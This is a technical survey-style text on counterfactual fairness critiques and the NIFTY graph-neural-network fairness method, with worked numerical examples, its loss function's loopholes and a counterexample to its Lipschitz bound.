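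Chikahara points out that this method aims at interventional fairness rather than counterfactual fairness. Interventional fairness compares what would happen to the whole population under different values of S. In the main experiments, this is the average condition that Kusner and colleagues rejected.

### Is it just demographic parity?

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) uses two theorems to argue that the criterion's causal modeling adds little to demographic parity. Demographic parity, in the form the paper uses, requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group.

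The first objection is that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. If U has the same distribution in both groups, the predictions that people with S = 1 would have received had their S been 0 have the same distribution as the actual predictions for people with S = 0. Counterfactual fairness requires those counterfactual predictions to have the same distribution as the actual predictions for people with S = 1, so the actual predictions have the same distribution in both groups. For example, the fair car insurer charges half of each race $200 and the other half $600. Kusner and colleagues had already called their criterion "a counterfactual analog of demographic parity" in an appendix.

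The second theorem is the converse of the first, and shows that one can turn any predictor that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. The proof defines U as the original predictor's output. Demographic parity guarantees that U is independent of S. A new predictor that outputs U doesn't depend on S, so it is counterfactually fair.

Silva accepts the first theorem only for a special case. The theorem fails if U is related to S, or if the predictor uses a cause of S, such as the mother's race when S is the child's race. Such a predictor can be counterfactually fair, but its predictions will usually differ between the groups. The theorem also doesn't cover path-specific versions of the criterion, which permit some effects of S.

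Silva rejects the second theorem because its U is a mathematical construct that need not correspond to anything that causes a person's features. For example, the lender from the previous section approves applicants exactly when S equals U. It approves half of each group and so satisfies demographic parity, yet a different S would have reversed every decision. Relabelling the lender's decisions as "U" would make them count as fair without changing anyone's outcome.

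Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity may not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. In their theorem, the analyst can choose the model after seeing the predictor. If the model is supposed to describe how the world works, the analyst can't choose it this way, and Silva is right that the two criteria differ.

A more practical issue arises in experiments by Rosenblatt and Witter, who reran the law-school study and added a simple method that doesn't use a causal model. The method calculates how many standard deviations an ordinary prediction lies from the average for the student's race and sex, then converts the result to the scale of the whole population. They then tested whether predictions differed between the four groups. A small p-value means that differences as large as those observed would be very unlikely if the groups' predictions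 had the same distribution.

| Predictor | Error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.881 | below 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
| Fair K (Level 2) | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | 0.908 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Simple rescaling | 0.919 | 0.98 |

Fair Add's predictions differed between groups, so its inputs were not independent of race and sex as the theory requires. The simple method passed the test and was more accurate than Fair K. Silva replies that a failure like Fair Add's results from a wrong causal model and doesn't count against the definition. That is true, but it also means practitioners can use demographic parity to check some of their assumptions. If U is supposed to be independent of S and the predictions depend only on U, a clear difference between groups shows that something in the model is wrong.

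The two sides also disagree about how to rank people within a group. The simple method keeps the order of the original predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter found that Fair K and Fair Add drastically reordered 40 Black men in the data. They argue that people will trust a system more if it preserves the order. Silva answers that there is little reason to defer to the original order, because the law-school data are noisy and a linear regression ranks students quite differently than their true first-year grades do. The original predictions may also be what one is trying to correct. But choosing a different order requires a reason to believe the causal model, and passing a test of demographic parity doesn't provide one.

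### Can one change a person's race or sex?

In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) discuss an algorithm that rejects a mortgage application from a woman named Nora. It is fairly clear what it would mean for her income to have been $60,000 instead of $40,000, but much less clear what it would mean for her not to have been Latina. Someone has to decide which other facts about her life would change, and different decisions can lead to contradictory answers. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that social categories often do not allow this kind of manipulation, and that counterfactual fairness may require an incoherent theory of what race is.

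Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggested that detecting discrimination may require constitutive models rather than causal ones. A constitutive relation is about what something consists of. Being unmarried, for example, is part of being a bachelor, not an effect of it. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) explains that many social scientists view racial categories similarly, as a social reality inseparable from historical differences in resources and opportunities. If these differences are part of race, then a model that treats race and family wealth as separate variables, with an arrow between them, misdescribes both.

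An applicant's counterfactual savings depend on what changing her race is taken to mean. Suppose she has savings of 3. Pay discrimination has reduced them by 1, and because of her group's history of exclusion, her family gave her 2 less than a typical family in the other group would have. If changing her race means only removing the pay discrimination, her counterfactual savings are 4. If it also means being born into a typical family of the other group, they are 6. A lender could therefore be fair under one interpretation and unfair under the other.

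In Kusner and colleagues' framework, an intervention just replaces an equation, and nobody needs to be able to carry it out. But this doesn't settle what the variable S stands for. In a footnote, Silva, who helped write the 2017 paper, describes the objection as the argument that because race has many components and no single intervention obviously controls them all, no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause. He calls this an "old favorite zombie". The conclusion doesn't follow, because pay discrimination can lower someone's savings even if there is no coherent way to change everything about her race at once.

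One way to make the question precise is to consider only how others perceive a person's race. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) mentions experiments in which researchers changed only the name on a job application, which is an attribute flip. Fawkes and colleagues note that a flip correctly shows how a decision would differ had the applicant's sex been different at the moment of applying. Her grades already exist by then, so they should stay the same. But a flip can't detect unfairness that acts through the grades, which counterfactual fairness was supposed to detect.

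The objection therefore shows that choosing what S means requires as much justification as choosing the equations. It doesn't show that race and sex have no effects. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that anyone who uses these counterfactuals state such choices and value judgements explicitly.

### Can fair decisions be bad policy?

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated a college choosing among 100,000 applicants. In their model, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and test scores. The college sees only race and test scores. Its decision-makers all want more students to graduate but differ in how much they also value admitting students from the disadvantaged group. For each of several causal fairness criteria, the researchers calculated the best policy that satisfied it.

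Under counterfactual fairness, the best policy was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance. Another policy would have produced more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group, so all the decision-makers would have preferred it.

A fair policy has to be a lottery because it must give every applicant the same chance of admission. Suppose the highest chance for any type of applicant is 90%. With a different race, an applicant of that type might have had any test score, and fairness requires her average chance across those possible scores to be 90% too. Since nobody's chance is above 90%, everyone in the other group must have a 90% chance, whatever their score. Anyone else in her own group would also have had a 90% chance with a different race, so their actual chance must be 90%. The number of places then determines the common chance. If the college also knew applicants'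 ages, and race didn't affect age, a fair policy could admit people on the basis of age but still not test scores.

The argument fails if an applicant's record determines her counterfactual score. For example, if race changed every applicant's score by exactly 10 points, the college could set admission thresholds 10 points apart and be fair. Model A is of this type. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such cases are rare, because race probably affects different people's scores in different ways. This connects the policy objection to the first one. A perfectly fair policy can use almost no information about applicants if we allow for realistic uncertainty about individuals. It can use more if we assume exact equations, but we can't verify those equations.

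"Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences" proves that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any counterfactually fair policy has an alternative that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer. The class contains only people who judge policies by outcomes such as graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks each applicant has a right not to lose a place because of her race might accept worse outcomes to protect that right.

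Silva replies that counterfactual fairness was never meant to produce good policy by itself. It restricts the information that a prediction can use, and one can then optimise the prediction and combine it with other goals. A college might predict first-year grades fairly and then reserve a minimum number of places for students from some backgrounds. Separating prediction from policy in this way is reasonable, but it gives up part of what the criterion originally promised. Applicants care mainly about the college's final decisions, which may no longer be counterfactually fair once it adds further rules.

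Silva considers a different criticism more fundamental. Suppose a business owner faces prejudice from local customers and is therefore more likely to default on a loan. A fair predictor disregards this extra risk, but the owner may still default and end up in debt. Silva suggests that governments, charities or lenders could share the cost of failure with the applicant, for example through public funds or tax incentives. This would address the problem, but a prediction algorithm cannot provide the institutions needed to do it.

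### Data that include only some people

Law-school data contain only people who got far enough to apply. Fawkes and colleagues argue that this undermines most of the causal models in the fairness literature, which assume that the background variables are independent of S. The assumption implies that if the male applicants had been born female, their grades would have had the same distribution as those of the female applicants. But many men who applied in the 1950s would never have gone to college if they had been women.

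Data on applicants alone can misstate the effect of disadvantage. Suppose U is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability in both groups, and disadvantage lowers the test score T by one point for people with S = 1, so T = U − S. Only people who score at least 2 apply. The applicants with S = 0 have scores of 2, 3 and 4, which average 3, and those with S = 1 have scores of 2 and 3, which average 2.5. The gap among applicants is therefore half a point, although disadvantage lowers scores by a full point.

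An analyst who sees only the applicants would conclude that disadvantage lowers scores by half a point, when it actually lowers them by a whole point. For an applicant with S = 1 and a score of 3, the analyst would calculate a counterfactual score of 3.5 instead of 4. The estimate is too low because the analyst's model doesn't account for the fact that disadvantaged people had to be better than average to become applicants.

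In this example, U is a perfectly fair score but violates demographic parity, because among applicants it averages 3 in one group and 3.5 in the other. Fawkes and colleagues prove that, when S and U are independent in the general population, all truly fair predictors satisfy demographic parity among the selected people only if selection leaves the counterfactual features independent of S. They also prove that a predictor that is fair according to the usual kind of model satisfies demographic parity on the data the model fits. They conclude that many applications of counterfactual fairness achieve only demographic parity, with no further causal meaning.

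Selection provably causes a problem in some datasets. The Adult dataset, which Chiappa and Gillam used in the census test described earlier, contains people from the 1994 US census who met conditions such as working more than zero hours and earning more than $100. A woman's chance of being in it was about 48% of a man's. For the usual models to be right, changing any woman's sex would have to roughly double her chance of selection. That is impossible for women who met the conditions, because their chance was already 100%. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that no model with independent background variables gives the correct counterfactuals for these data. Such models are safe if the data cover the whole population or a random sample of it, and the independence assumption holds in that population. Fawkes and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for race, which is related from birth to family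 income, education and neighbourhood.

They also give the example of a student whose disability halves the time she can study, but who still earns the grades to apply to law school. She is probably exceptional, but the usual model would treat her as an average applicant without a disability. Silva disagrees. Suppose a predictor increases with both the score a person would get with the disability and the score they would get without it, and the disability never improves anyone's score. If the student has the same actual score as someone without the disability, the predictor must then predict that she will do at least as well.

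In the numerical example, each side is partly right. The analyst's model gives the disadvantaged applicant who scored 3 a counterfactual score of 3.5, so she ranks above an advantaged applicant who scored 3, as Silva says. But she should rank equal to an advantaged applicant who scored 4, and the model ranks her below him. Silva agrees that selection is an extremely important problem for causal models.

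### What remains of the criterion

If nobody can justify a particular set of equations, a predictor can still use features that the sensitive attribute S doesn't affect, provided that the causal graph is right. If there are no such features, an analyst can report bounds. For example, the analyst might show that at least 20 of 40 rejected applicants would have got a loan if their value of S had been different, but usually can't tell which ones.

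If the criterion amounts to demographic parity in practice, a lender might as well use the simpler rescaling method. The lender would still have to decide whom to approve within each group, with no causal grounds for that choice.

Even if changing a person's race as a whole makes no sense, the criterion can apply to something narrower, such as pay discrimination or the race an employer perceives. Each needs its own causal model, and a predictor can be fair with respect to one and unfair with respect to another.

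If the policy objection holds, the criterion is better suited to predictions than to final decisions. If selection has distorted the data, a lender or law school needs information about people who never applied to correct its predictions, and it rarely has that information.

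## How does a triplet-based objective train a graph network to ignore a sensitive attribute?

NIFTY, a 2021 method by Agarwal and colleagues, needs no causal model. It trains a graph neural network on altered copies of its data until a person gets nearly the same embedding whether the recorded S is 0 or 1. The name is short for "unifying fairness and stability". An embedding is stable if small random errors in the data barely change it, and Agarwal and colleagues treat fairness as a similar property, in which changing S barely changes the embedding.

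### The definition

The encoder is the part of the network that computes embeddings, and ENC(u) is its output for node u. NIFTY counts an encoder as fair if, for every node u,

ENC(u) = ENC(ũˢ)

where ũˢ is a copy of u with the opposite value of S and everything else the same. This is an attribute flip, so an applicant's copy keeps her recorded savings even if S affected them.

The flipped copy also keeps all of its edges. In one of the three datasets that Agarwal and colleagues built for their experiments, an edge joins criminal defendants with similar past records and demographics. If race is one of those demographics, changing a defendant's race would change some of their edges under that rule, but the copy leaves them as they were.

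The definition also requires the two embeddings to be identical, whereas Kusner and colleagues only required predictions to have the same distribution. A classifier that receives only the embedding will therefore make the same prediction before and after the flip.

### Three views of each node

In every round of training, the program makes two altered copies of each node, one with added noise and one with the sensitive attribute flipped. The original and the two copies are the node's three views.

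For the noisy copy, the program goes through the features other than S, picks each one with probability p_n, and adds a random number to those it has picked:

x̃ = x + r ∘ δ

Here x is the node's list of features, r is a list of zeros and ones that marks the chosen features, δ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, and ∘ multiplies r and δ entry by entry. The program also drops each edge with probability p_e.

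The experiments used p_n = 0.1 and p_e = 0.001. The German credit graph has 1,000 bank clients, 27 features per client and 22,242 edges, so each round alters two or three of a client's features on average and removes about 22 edges from the whole graph. A typical client has 44 edges and a better than 95% chance of keeping them all, so most of the noise is in the features.

The flipped copy changes only S. A diagram in the workshop version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues shows a node with S = 1 and another feature equal to 5. In the flipped copy, S is 0 and the other feature is still 5. In the noisy copy, S is still 1, but the other feature is 4.5 and an edge is missing.

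Random dropping removes edges within and between groups in proportion, so homophily stays about the same. *Biased Edge Dropout in NIFTY for Fair Graph Representation Learning* (Caldart, Pasa and colleagues, 2022) changes this step so that a larger share of the dropped edges join people with the same S. On credit-card default data, this lowered the unfairness score (the percentage of test nodes whose predicted label changes when S is flipped) from 0.78% to 0.08% in one setting. On the German data, it raised the score in some settings.

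One encoder, with one set of weights, computes the embeddings of all three views: z for the original, z̃ for the noisy copy and z̃ˢ for the flipped copy. Researchers call this a Siamese network. In the experiments, the encoder had a single message-passing layer and each embedding had 16 numbers.

### The similarity loss

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. NIFTY measures how far apart two embeddings a and b are by their cosine distance:

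D(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The product a · b is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The distance is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

The similarity loss for a node compares its original embedding z with an altered one z̃:

L_s = ½ [ D(t(z), sg(z̃)) + D(t(z̃), sg(z)) ]

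Training uses the average loss over all training nodes. The function t, called the predictor (unrelated to the predictor Ŷ of earlier sections), is a small extra layer that converts one view's embedding into an estimate of the other's. The stop-gradient, sg, affects only how the weights are adjusted, not the value of the loss. To adjust each weight, the program calculates the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight changes the loss, and treats anything inside sg as a constant. The first term therefore moves t(z) towards z̃ while z̃ is held fixed, and the second moves t(z̃) towards a fixed z.

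A loss that only rewards similarity can be minimized by giving every node the same embedding, which makes all distances zero but leaves the embeddings useless. The predictor and the stop-gradient come from earlier methods for learning from images, which used them to make this collapse less likely.

The classic triplet loss avoids collapse in a different way. It takes an example a, a second example p of the same kind and a third example n of another kind, such as two photographs of one person and a photograph of someone else:

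max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m)

The margin m is a fixed number. If two photographs of the same person are 0.1 apart, the stranger's is 0.3 away and m is 0.5, the loss is 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.3. Training lowers the loss by pulling the matching pair together and pushing the stranger's photograph away. The loss reaches zero only when the stranger's photograph is at least m farther away than the match, so giving every photograph the same embedding would leave a loss of 0.5.

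The objective that Agarwal and colleagues call "triplet-based" uses three views of each node and trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings. It has no negative example. Using the flipped copy as one would train the encoder to make embeddings depend on S.

The formula for L_s contains one altered embedding, but the algorithm computes two. The most natural reading is that the program applies the formula to both the noisy copy and the flipped copy, then combines the results. The calculations below follow this reading and average the two results.

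### The total loss

The embeddings also have to be useful for prediction, so NIFTY adds a classification loss L_c:

L = (1 − λ) L_c + λ L_s

L_c is the binary cross-entropy. For one person, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. λ sets the balance. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training, and at λ = 1 the labels are not used, so the collapsed solution would have the lowest possible loss. Agarwal and colleagues used λ = 0.6 in their main experiments.

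Each round of training starts by rescaling some of the encoder's weights, a step the next section explains. The program then makes the altered copies, computes the embeddings and the loss, and adjusts the encoder, the predictor t and the classifier together. The experiments ran for 1,000 rounds.

### One training step with numbers

Ben has S = 0 and savings of 2 (in thousands of dollars). He has one friend, whose savings are 1, and he repaid his loan. Suppose the encoder currently computes this embedding:

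(own savings, friend's savings + w × own S)

with w = 1. The rescaling step leaves these particular weights as they are. Suppose also that the noise adds 1 to Ben's savings and drops no edge.

| View | S | Own savings | Embedding | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 2 | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Noisy | 0 | 3 | (3, 1) | 0.010 |
| Flipped | 1 | 2 | (2, 2) | 0.051 |

If t initially returns its input unchanged, the two terms of L_s are equal in each comparison. The average over the noisy and flipped copies is (0.010 + 0.051) / 2 ≈ 0.031.

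In this example, the classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). Ben's score is 1, which gives a 73% probability of repayment. Since he did repay, L_c = −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31, and the total loss is 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.6 × 0.031 ≈ 0.14. The flipped copy's score is 0, which gives a probability of 50%, so at this stage Ben's prediction depends heavily on his recorded S.

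The next table gives the effect of lowering w, with everything else fixed.

| w | Flipped embedding | Distance from original | Flipped copy's predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | 0.051 | 50% |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | 0.016 | 62% |
| 0 | (2, 1) | 0 | 73% |

The gradient step therefore lowers w slightly. This doesn't change Ben's classification loss, because his S is 0 and w has no effect on his original embedding. For people with S = 1, w does affect the embedding. If S helps to predict repayment, their classification loss may be lower when w stays above zero, and λ determines whether this outweighs the triplet loss.

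The encoder can also reduce the distance without lowering w, for example by dividing the second coordinate by ten. Ben's original and flipped embeddings then become (2, 0.1) and (2, 0.2), and the distance between them falls from 0.051 to 0.001. But a classifier that multiplies the second coordinate by ten before subtracting it from the first still gives Ben 73% and his flipped copy 50%. S can therefore have a large effect on the prediction even when the similarity loss is small.

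### What a loss of zero allows

A similarity loss of zero does not guarantee that the encoder satisfies NIFTY's definition, partly because cosine distance ignores vector length. Suppose an encoder gives Ben (1, 1) when his S is 0 and (3, 3) when it is 1. Both vectors point the same way, so the distance between them is zero. The noisy copy doesn't raise the loss either, because it keeps Ben's S and its vector points the same way too. But a classifier that adds the coordinates and subtracts 4 gives the two vectors scores of −2 and +2, so the predicted probability of repayment rises from 12% to 88%.

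The predictor t creates a second loophole. Suppose the encoder produces (c, +1) for people with S = 1 and (c, −1) for people with S = 0, where c summarises their other features and the second coordinate records S. If the loss involved only the original and the flipped copy, t could learn to reverse the sign of the second coordinate. This would turn each view's embedding into the other's and make the loss zero. The predictor in the experiments was a single linear layer, which can represent this operation.

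Including the noisy copy closes this loophole. Take c = 2 and a person with S = 1, and suppose the noise hardly changes c. The original embedding is (2, 1), the noisy one is about the same, and the flipped one is (2, −1). The sign-reversing t turns the original into (2, −1), which matches the flipped copy but is 0.4 away from the noisy one, so the average loss is 0.2. A t that sets the second coordinate to zero lowers the loss to about 0.11, its distance from each copy. No t can bring the loss to zero, because t(z) would have to point in the directions of both (2, 1) and (2, −1). To lower the loss further, the encoder itself has to reduce the share of S in the embedding.

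This protection depends on comparing the noisy copy with the original. The NIFTY training command in the code that Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik (2021) released has the paper's settings of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.001, but it lists the feature and edge rates twice each. That would fit a program that makes two perturbed views and compares them with each other. Caldart and colleagues similarly describe the loss as increasing the similarity between altered copies of the same node. If one copy keeps S and the other flips it, they always have opposite values of S, and a sign-reversing t brings the loss back to zero.

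Trained networks do not always exploit this loophole. In the sample run included with the released code, NIFTY lowered the unfairness score on the German credit graph from 29.6% to 0%. Flipping S changed none of the test predictions, although the embeddings may still have contained information about S.

The experiments also used a projection head, a two-layer network that follows the encoder and does not appear in the formulas. If the program compares the views after this head but the classifier uses the embedding from before it, the head could remove S from the comparison while leaving it in the embedding.

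### Deleting the attribute satisfies the definition

A much simpler way to meet NIFTY's definition is to delete S from the inputs. The original and the flipped copy are then the same data, so any encoder gives them the same embedding, and the unfairness score is zero before training begins. Agarwal and colleagues list the unfairness score of a rival method, FairGCN, as "N/A" in their table because FairGCN does not use S as an input.

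A network that fully achieves NIFTY's aim therefore behaves as if it had no access to S. This is close to fairness through unawareness, and it has the same weakness with proxies. In the car insurance example, the price that overcharges one race stays the same when S is flipped, while the fair price changes because it depends on X − S. If an embedding contained X − S, the similarity loss would generally penalise it, so training would push the encoder away from the quantity used to set a counterfactually fair price.

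The noisy copies do little to stop the encoder from using proxies for S. Every feature other than S has the same chance of receiving noise, so a postcode that reveals race is no more likely to receive it than a feature unrelated to race. If the postcode helps to predict repayment, minimizing the classification loss encourages the encoder to use it.

Agarwal and colleagues explain their definition by saying that embeddings should be independent of the sensitive attribute. In a proof about classifiers, they take this to mean that the mutual information between the embedding and S is zero, so nobody could learn anything about S from the embedding. The definition doesn't guarantee that. In the savings data from the previous section, only people with S = 1 have savings of 4. An encoder that outputs only savings gives the same embedding when S is flipped, as the definition requires, but an embedding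 of 4 shows that the person has S = 1. A narrower part of their result still holds, which is that if a flip doesn't change the embedding, it doesn't change the classifier's output either.

In *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022) object that the definition implicitly assumes S has no causal effect on other features or on the network's edges. If that were true, flipping S would produce the correct counterfactual, and there would be no proxies like the red car. They think the assumption is often false, since race can influence where people live and whom they know.

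### One node or every node?

It is also unclear which nodes' S the method flips. The definition changes the S of node u alone, as does the diagram in the workshop version. But Agarwal and colleagues also describe an augmented graph that contains an altered copy of every node, which would mean flipping every node's S in the same graph. Ma and colleagues express the earlier definition as a change to one node's attribute, but their description of the methods in their experiments says that NIFTY flips the attribute of all nodes. The commands published with the code include no setting for this choice.

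Flipping every node's sensitive attribute at once is practical because it takes only one pass through the network. Flipping one node at a time, with the rest of the graph unchanged, would take a separate calculation for each of the 18,876 nodes in the graph of defendants.

The two procedures can give very different results. In the small network from the first section, Ana has S = 0. One of her four friends has S = 1 and the other three have S = 0. S is the only feature and all weights are 1.

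| Whose S changes | Ana's value after one layer | Ana's value after two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1 | 2 |
| Ana's only | 2 | 7 |
| Everyone's | 4 | 11 |

An encoder can also pass the test that flips one node's S but fail the test that flips every node's S. Suppose a one-layer encoder ignores a person's own S and adds up the S of her neighbours. Flipping Ana's S alone leaves her value at 1, so the encoder satisfies the definition as written. Flipping everyone's S changes her value to 3. This matters when there is homophily. Caldart and colleagues report that 81% of the edges in the German credit graph join clients of the same sex, so the neighbours' recorded sex is a good clue to the client's own. A one-layer encoder that uses this clue still passes the one-node test, even though S is among its inputs.

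The reverse can happen when an embedding contains the number of friends who share a person's S. Ana has three such friends. If everyone's S flips, she still has three, so the embedding passes. If only hers flips, she has one, so the embedding fails.

The same uncertainty affects the unfairness score, which Agarwal and colleagues define as the percentage of test nodes whose predicted label changes when "the node's sensitive attribute" is flipped. An encoder that relies on neighbours' S could score zero if the evaluation flips one person's S at a time, and much higher if it flips everyone's at once.

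## What do Lipschitz-controlled weights guarantee?

Besides using the similarity loss, NIFTY rescales part of the encoder at the start of every training round. Agarwal and colleagues use this rescaling to derive a limit on how far flipping a person's S can move her embedding. The limit is correct for a one-layer encoder, like the one in their experiments, as long as only her own S changes, but it is wrong for encoders with more layers.

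### Lipschitz constants and spectral norms

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K |x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y. The bars stand for the length of a vector or the absolute value of a number. If f(x) = 3x + 2, then K is 3, because inputs that are 1 apart always give outputs that are 3 apart. The function that replaces negative numbers with zero, a common choice for σ in a graph neural network, has K = 1. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants.

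For multiplication by a matrix W, the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. This factor is called the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) lengthens (1, 0) to (2, 1). Power iteration finds the norm, starting from almost any vector x. Each step multiplies x by W and divides the new length by the old one to estimate the norm. It then multiplies Wx by the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped, which for this matrix is W again) to get the next x.

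| Round | x | W times x | Growth in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2.236 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (14, 13) | 2.984 |
| 3 | (41, 40) | (122, 121) | 2.9998 |

The vectors turn towards (1, 1), the direction that W stretches most. W turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), so its norm is 3.

NIFTY divides each self-weight matrix W_a by its norm:

new h_u = σ((W_a / ‖W_a‖) h_u + W_n Σ h_v)

Dividing the example matrix by 3 gives a matrix that leaves (1, 1) unchanged, shrinks (1, −1) to a third of its length, and lengthens no vector. The neighbour weights W_n stay as they are.

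The rescaling sets the norm of W_a to exactly 1 rather than capping it at 1. If training had reduced the norm to 0.5, the rescaling would double every entry of W_a, including the entries that multiply S. It also doesn't distinguish S from the other features. A matrix can have a norm of 1 whether it discards S or passes on only S.

### The theorems and their proofs

Theorem 1 covers any change to a node's features or edges. Let b_u be a list that contains u's features, followed by a 1 for each node that is u's neighbour and a 0 for each node that isn't. If ũ is an altered copy of u and the encoder has K layers, then according to the theorem

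|ENC(ũ) − ENC(u)| ≤ ‖W_a¹‖ ‖W_a²‖ ⋯ ‖W_aᴷ‖ |b̃_u − b_u|

where the superscripts number the layers. Theorem 2 applies this to an attribute flip. A flip changes one entry of b_u by 1, so the last factor is 1:

|ENC(ũˢ) − ENC(u)| ≤ ‖W_a¹‖ ‖W_a²‖ ⋯ ‖W_aᴷ‖

After the rescaling, every factor on the right is 1, so a flip should move an embedding by at most 1, however many layers there are.

The proof of Theorem 1 goes as follows.

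1. Write out the layer formula for u and for ũ, and subtract one from the other.
2. Because σ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the change in u's new vector is no longer than W_a(h̃_u − h_u) + W_n(Σ̃ h_v − Σ h_v), where Σ̃ is the sum over the neighbours of ũ.
3. Drop the term with W_n. Agarwal and colleagues argue that it is close to zero because training removes each edge with a very small probability.
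4. The remaining term is at most ‖W_a‖ times as long as h̃_u − h_u.
5. Repeat this for every layer and multiply the factors.

They prove Theorem 2 "analogously".

Step 3 is a problem even for Theorem 1. Suppose Ana's encoder has one layer with W_a = 1 and W_n = 0.5, savings are the only feature, and she loses her link to the friend with savings of 3. One entry of her list b changes from 1 to 0, so the theorem limits the change in her embedding to 1, but the embedding falls by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Such a change can be large even if it is unlikely. A valid bound for missing edges has to depend on the size of the neighbours' features. *Reinforcement Learning for Global-Local Control of Dynamic Networks* (2026) bounds the effect of changes in both features and edge weights, and it assumes an upper limit on the features to do so.

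In Theorem 2, the dropped term is exactly zero in the first layer, because a flip removes no edges and the neighbours' vectors are still their recorded features. It need not be zero in the second layer, because Ana's friends received her S in the first layer and their vectors have changed too. The proof leaves this change out by using the same h_v for the original and the altered network.

### A network that breaks the limit

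In the network from the first section, Ana has S = 0 and one of her four friends has S = 1. Let S be the only feature, let W_a = 1 and W_n = 0.5 in both layers, and let σ leave every number unchanged. Since W_a is already 1, NIFTY's rescaling has no effect.

| | Ana after layer 1 | Friends after layer 1 | Ana after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has S = 0 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Ana has S = 1 | 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 |

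After one layer, the flip has changed Ana's value by 1, which is within Theorem 2's limit. After two layers it has changed it by 2, which is twice the limit. One unit of this change stayed with Ana through both layers. The other came from her four friends, who each received half a unit in the first layer and returned half of that in the second (4 × 0.25 = 1). The result would be the same if σ replaced negative numbers with zero, because none of the numbers here are negative.

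The excess grows with the number of friends. With these weights, a flip changes the value of a person with d friends by 1 + d/4 after two layers, whether or not the friends know each other. The average number of links is 44 in the German credit graph and 96 in the credit-card graph, which would give changes of 12 and 25. Larger neighbour weights increase the change further, and NIFTY's rescaling does not limit them.

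If the network averages the neighbours' vectors, each friend still receives half a unit from Ana, their only neighbour, but she gets back only half of the average, or 0.25. Her value changes by 1.25, which is still more than the limit.

Agarwal and colleagues used a single message-passing layer in their experiments, so this counterexample doesn't apply to their encoder if the flip changes one person's S at a time. But if NIFTY flips everyone's S at once, as Dong and colleagues describe it, Theorem 2 doesn't apply, and the limit of 1 fails after a single layer. Ana's value then goes from 0.5 to 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5.

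*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (2024) repeats the proof for Fairwos, its method for developers who do not know S. The theorem has the same product of self-weight norms, and the proof assumes the neighbour term is exactly 0. This assumption is harder to justify for Fairwos than for NIFTY, because Fairwos looks for counterfactuals among the other nodes in the training set. Another person usually has different neighbours, so the term can be large even in the first layer.

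### A bound that includes the neighbours

One can repair the proof by keeping the term that step 3 drops. Write a_k for ‖W_aᵏ‖ and n_k for ‖W_nᵏ‖, and let Δ_k(u) be the length of the change in u's vector after layer k. Then

Δ_k(u) ≤ a_k Δ_{k−1}(u) + n_k Σ Δ_{k−1}(v)

where the sum runs over u's neighbours. If only u's S flips, Δ_0 is 1 for u and 0 for everyone else. After the first layer, the change is at most a_1 for u and at most n_1 for each neighbour. After the second,

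Δ_2(u) ≤ a_1 a_2 + d n_1 n_2

where d is the number of u's neighbours. For Ana this gives 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2, exactly the change in the table. No smaller bound that uses only the norms and the number of neighbours can therefore be correct.

With more layers, the bound is a sum over all the paths that information can take from u back to u, including staying at u. At each layer, the information either stays where it is, which contributes a factor of a_k, or moves along an edge, which contributes a factor of n_k. With three layers, Ana's S can stay at her node throughout, which contributes 1, or travel to one of her four friends and back, waiting for one layer before, during or after the trip. Each of these 4 × 3 paths contributes 0.25, so the total is 1 + 4 × 3 × 0.25 = 4.

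Researchers had published bounds of this kind for other purposes. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (2023) proves one by induction for a broad class of networks, with separate terms for a node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors. The version in *Topological Neural Networks* (2024) represents each layer by a matrix c_r I + c_a A, where the identity matrix I keeps information in place and the adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. Both works are about information from distant nodes getting lost on the way, whereas the worry with an attribute flip is that too much information returns. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) has a similar result for a standard design that gives each link less weight when the nodes it connects have many links.

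A simpler bound holds however many people's attributes flip. If nobody has more than D neighbours, no embedding can change by more than

(a_1 + n_1 D)(a_2 + n_2 D) ⋯ (a_K + n_K D)

For Ana's network with two layers, the simpler bound is 3 × 3 = 9. Her value changes by only 4 when everyone's S flips, so this bound is loose.

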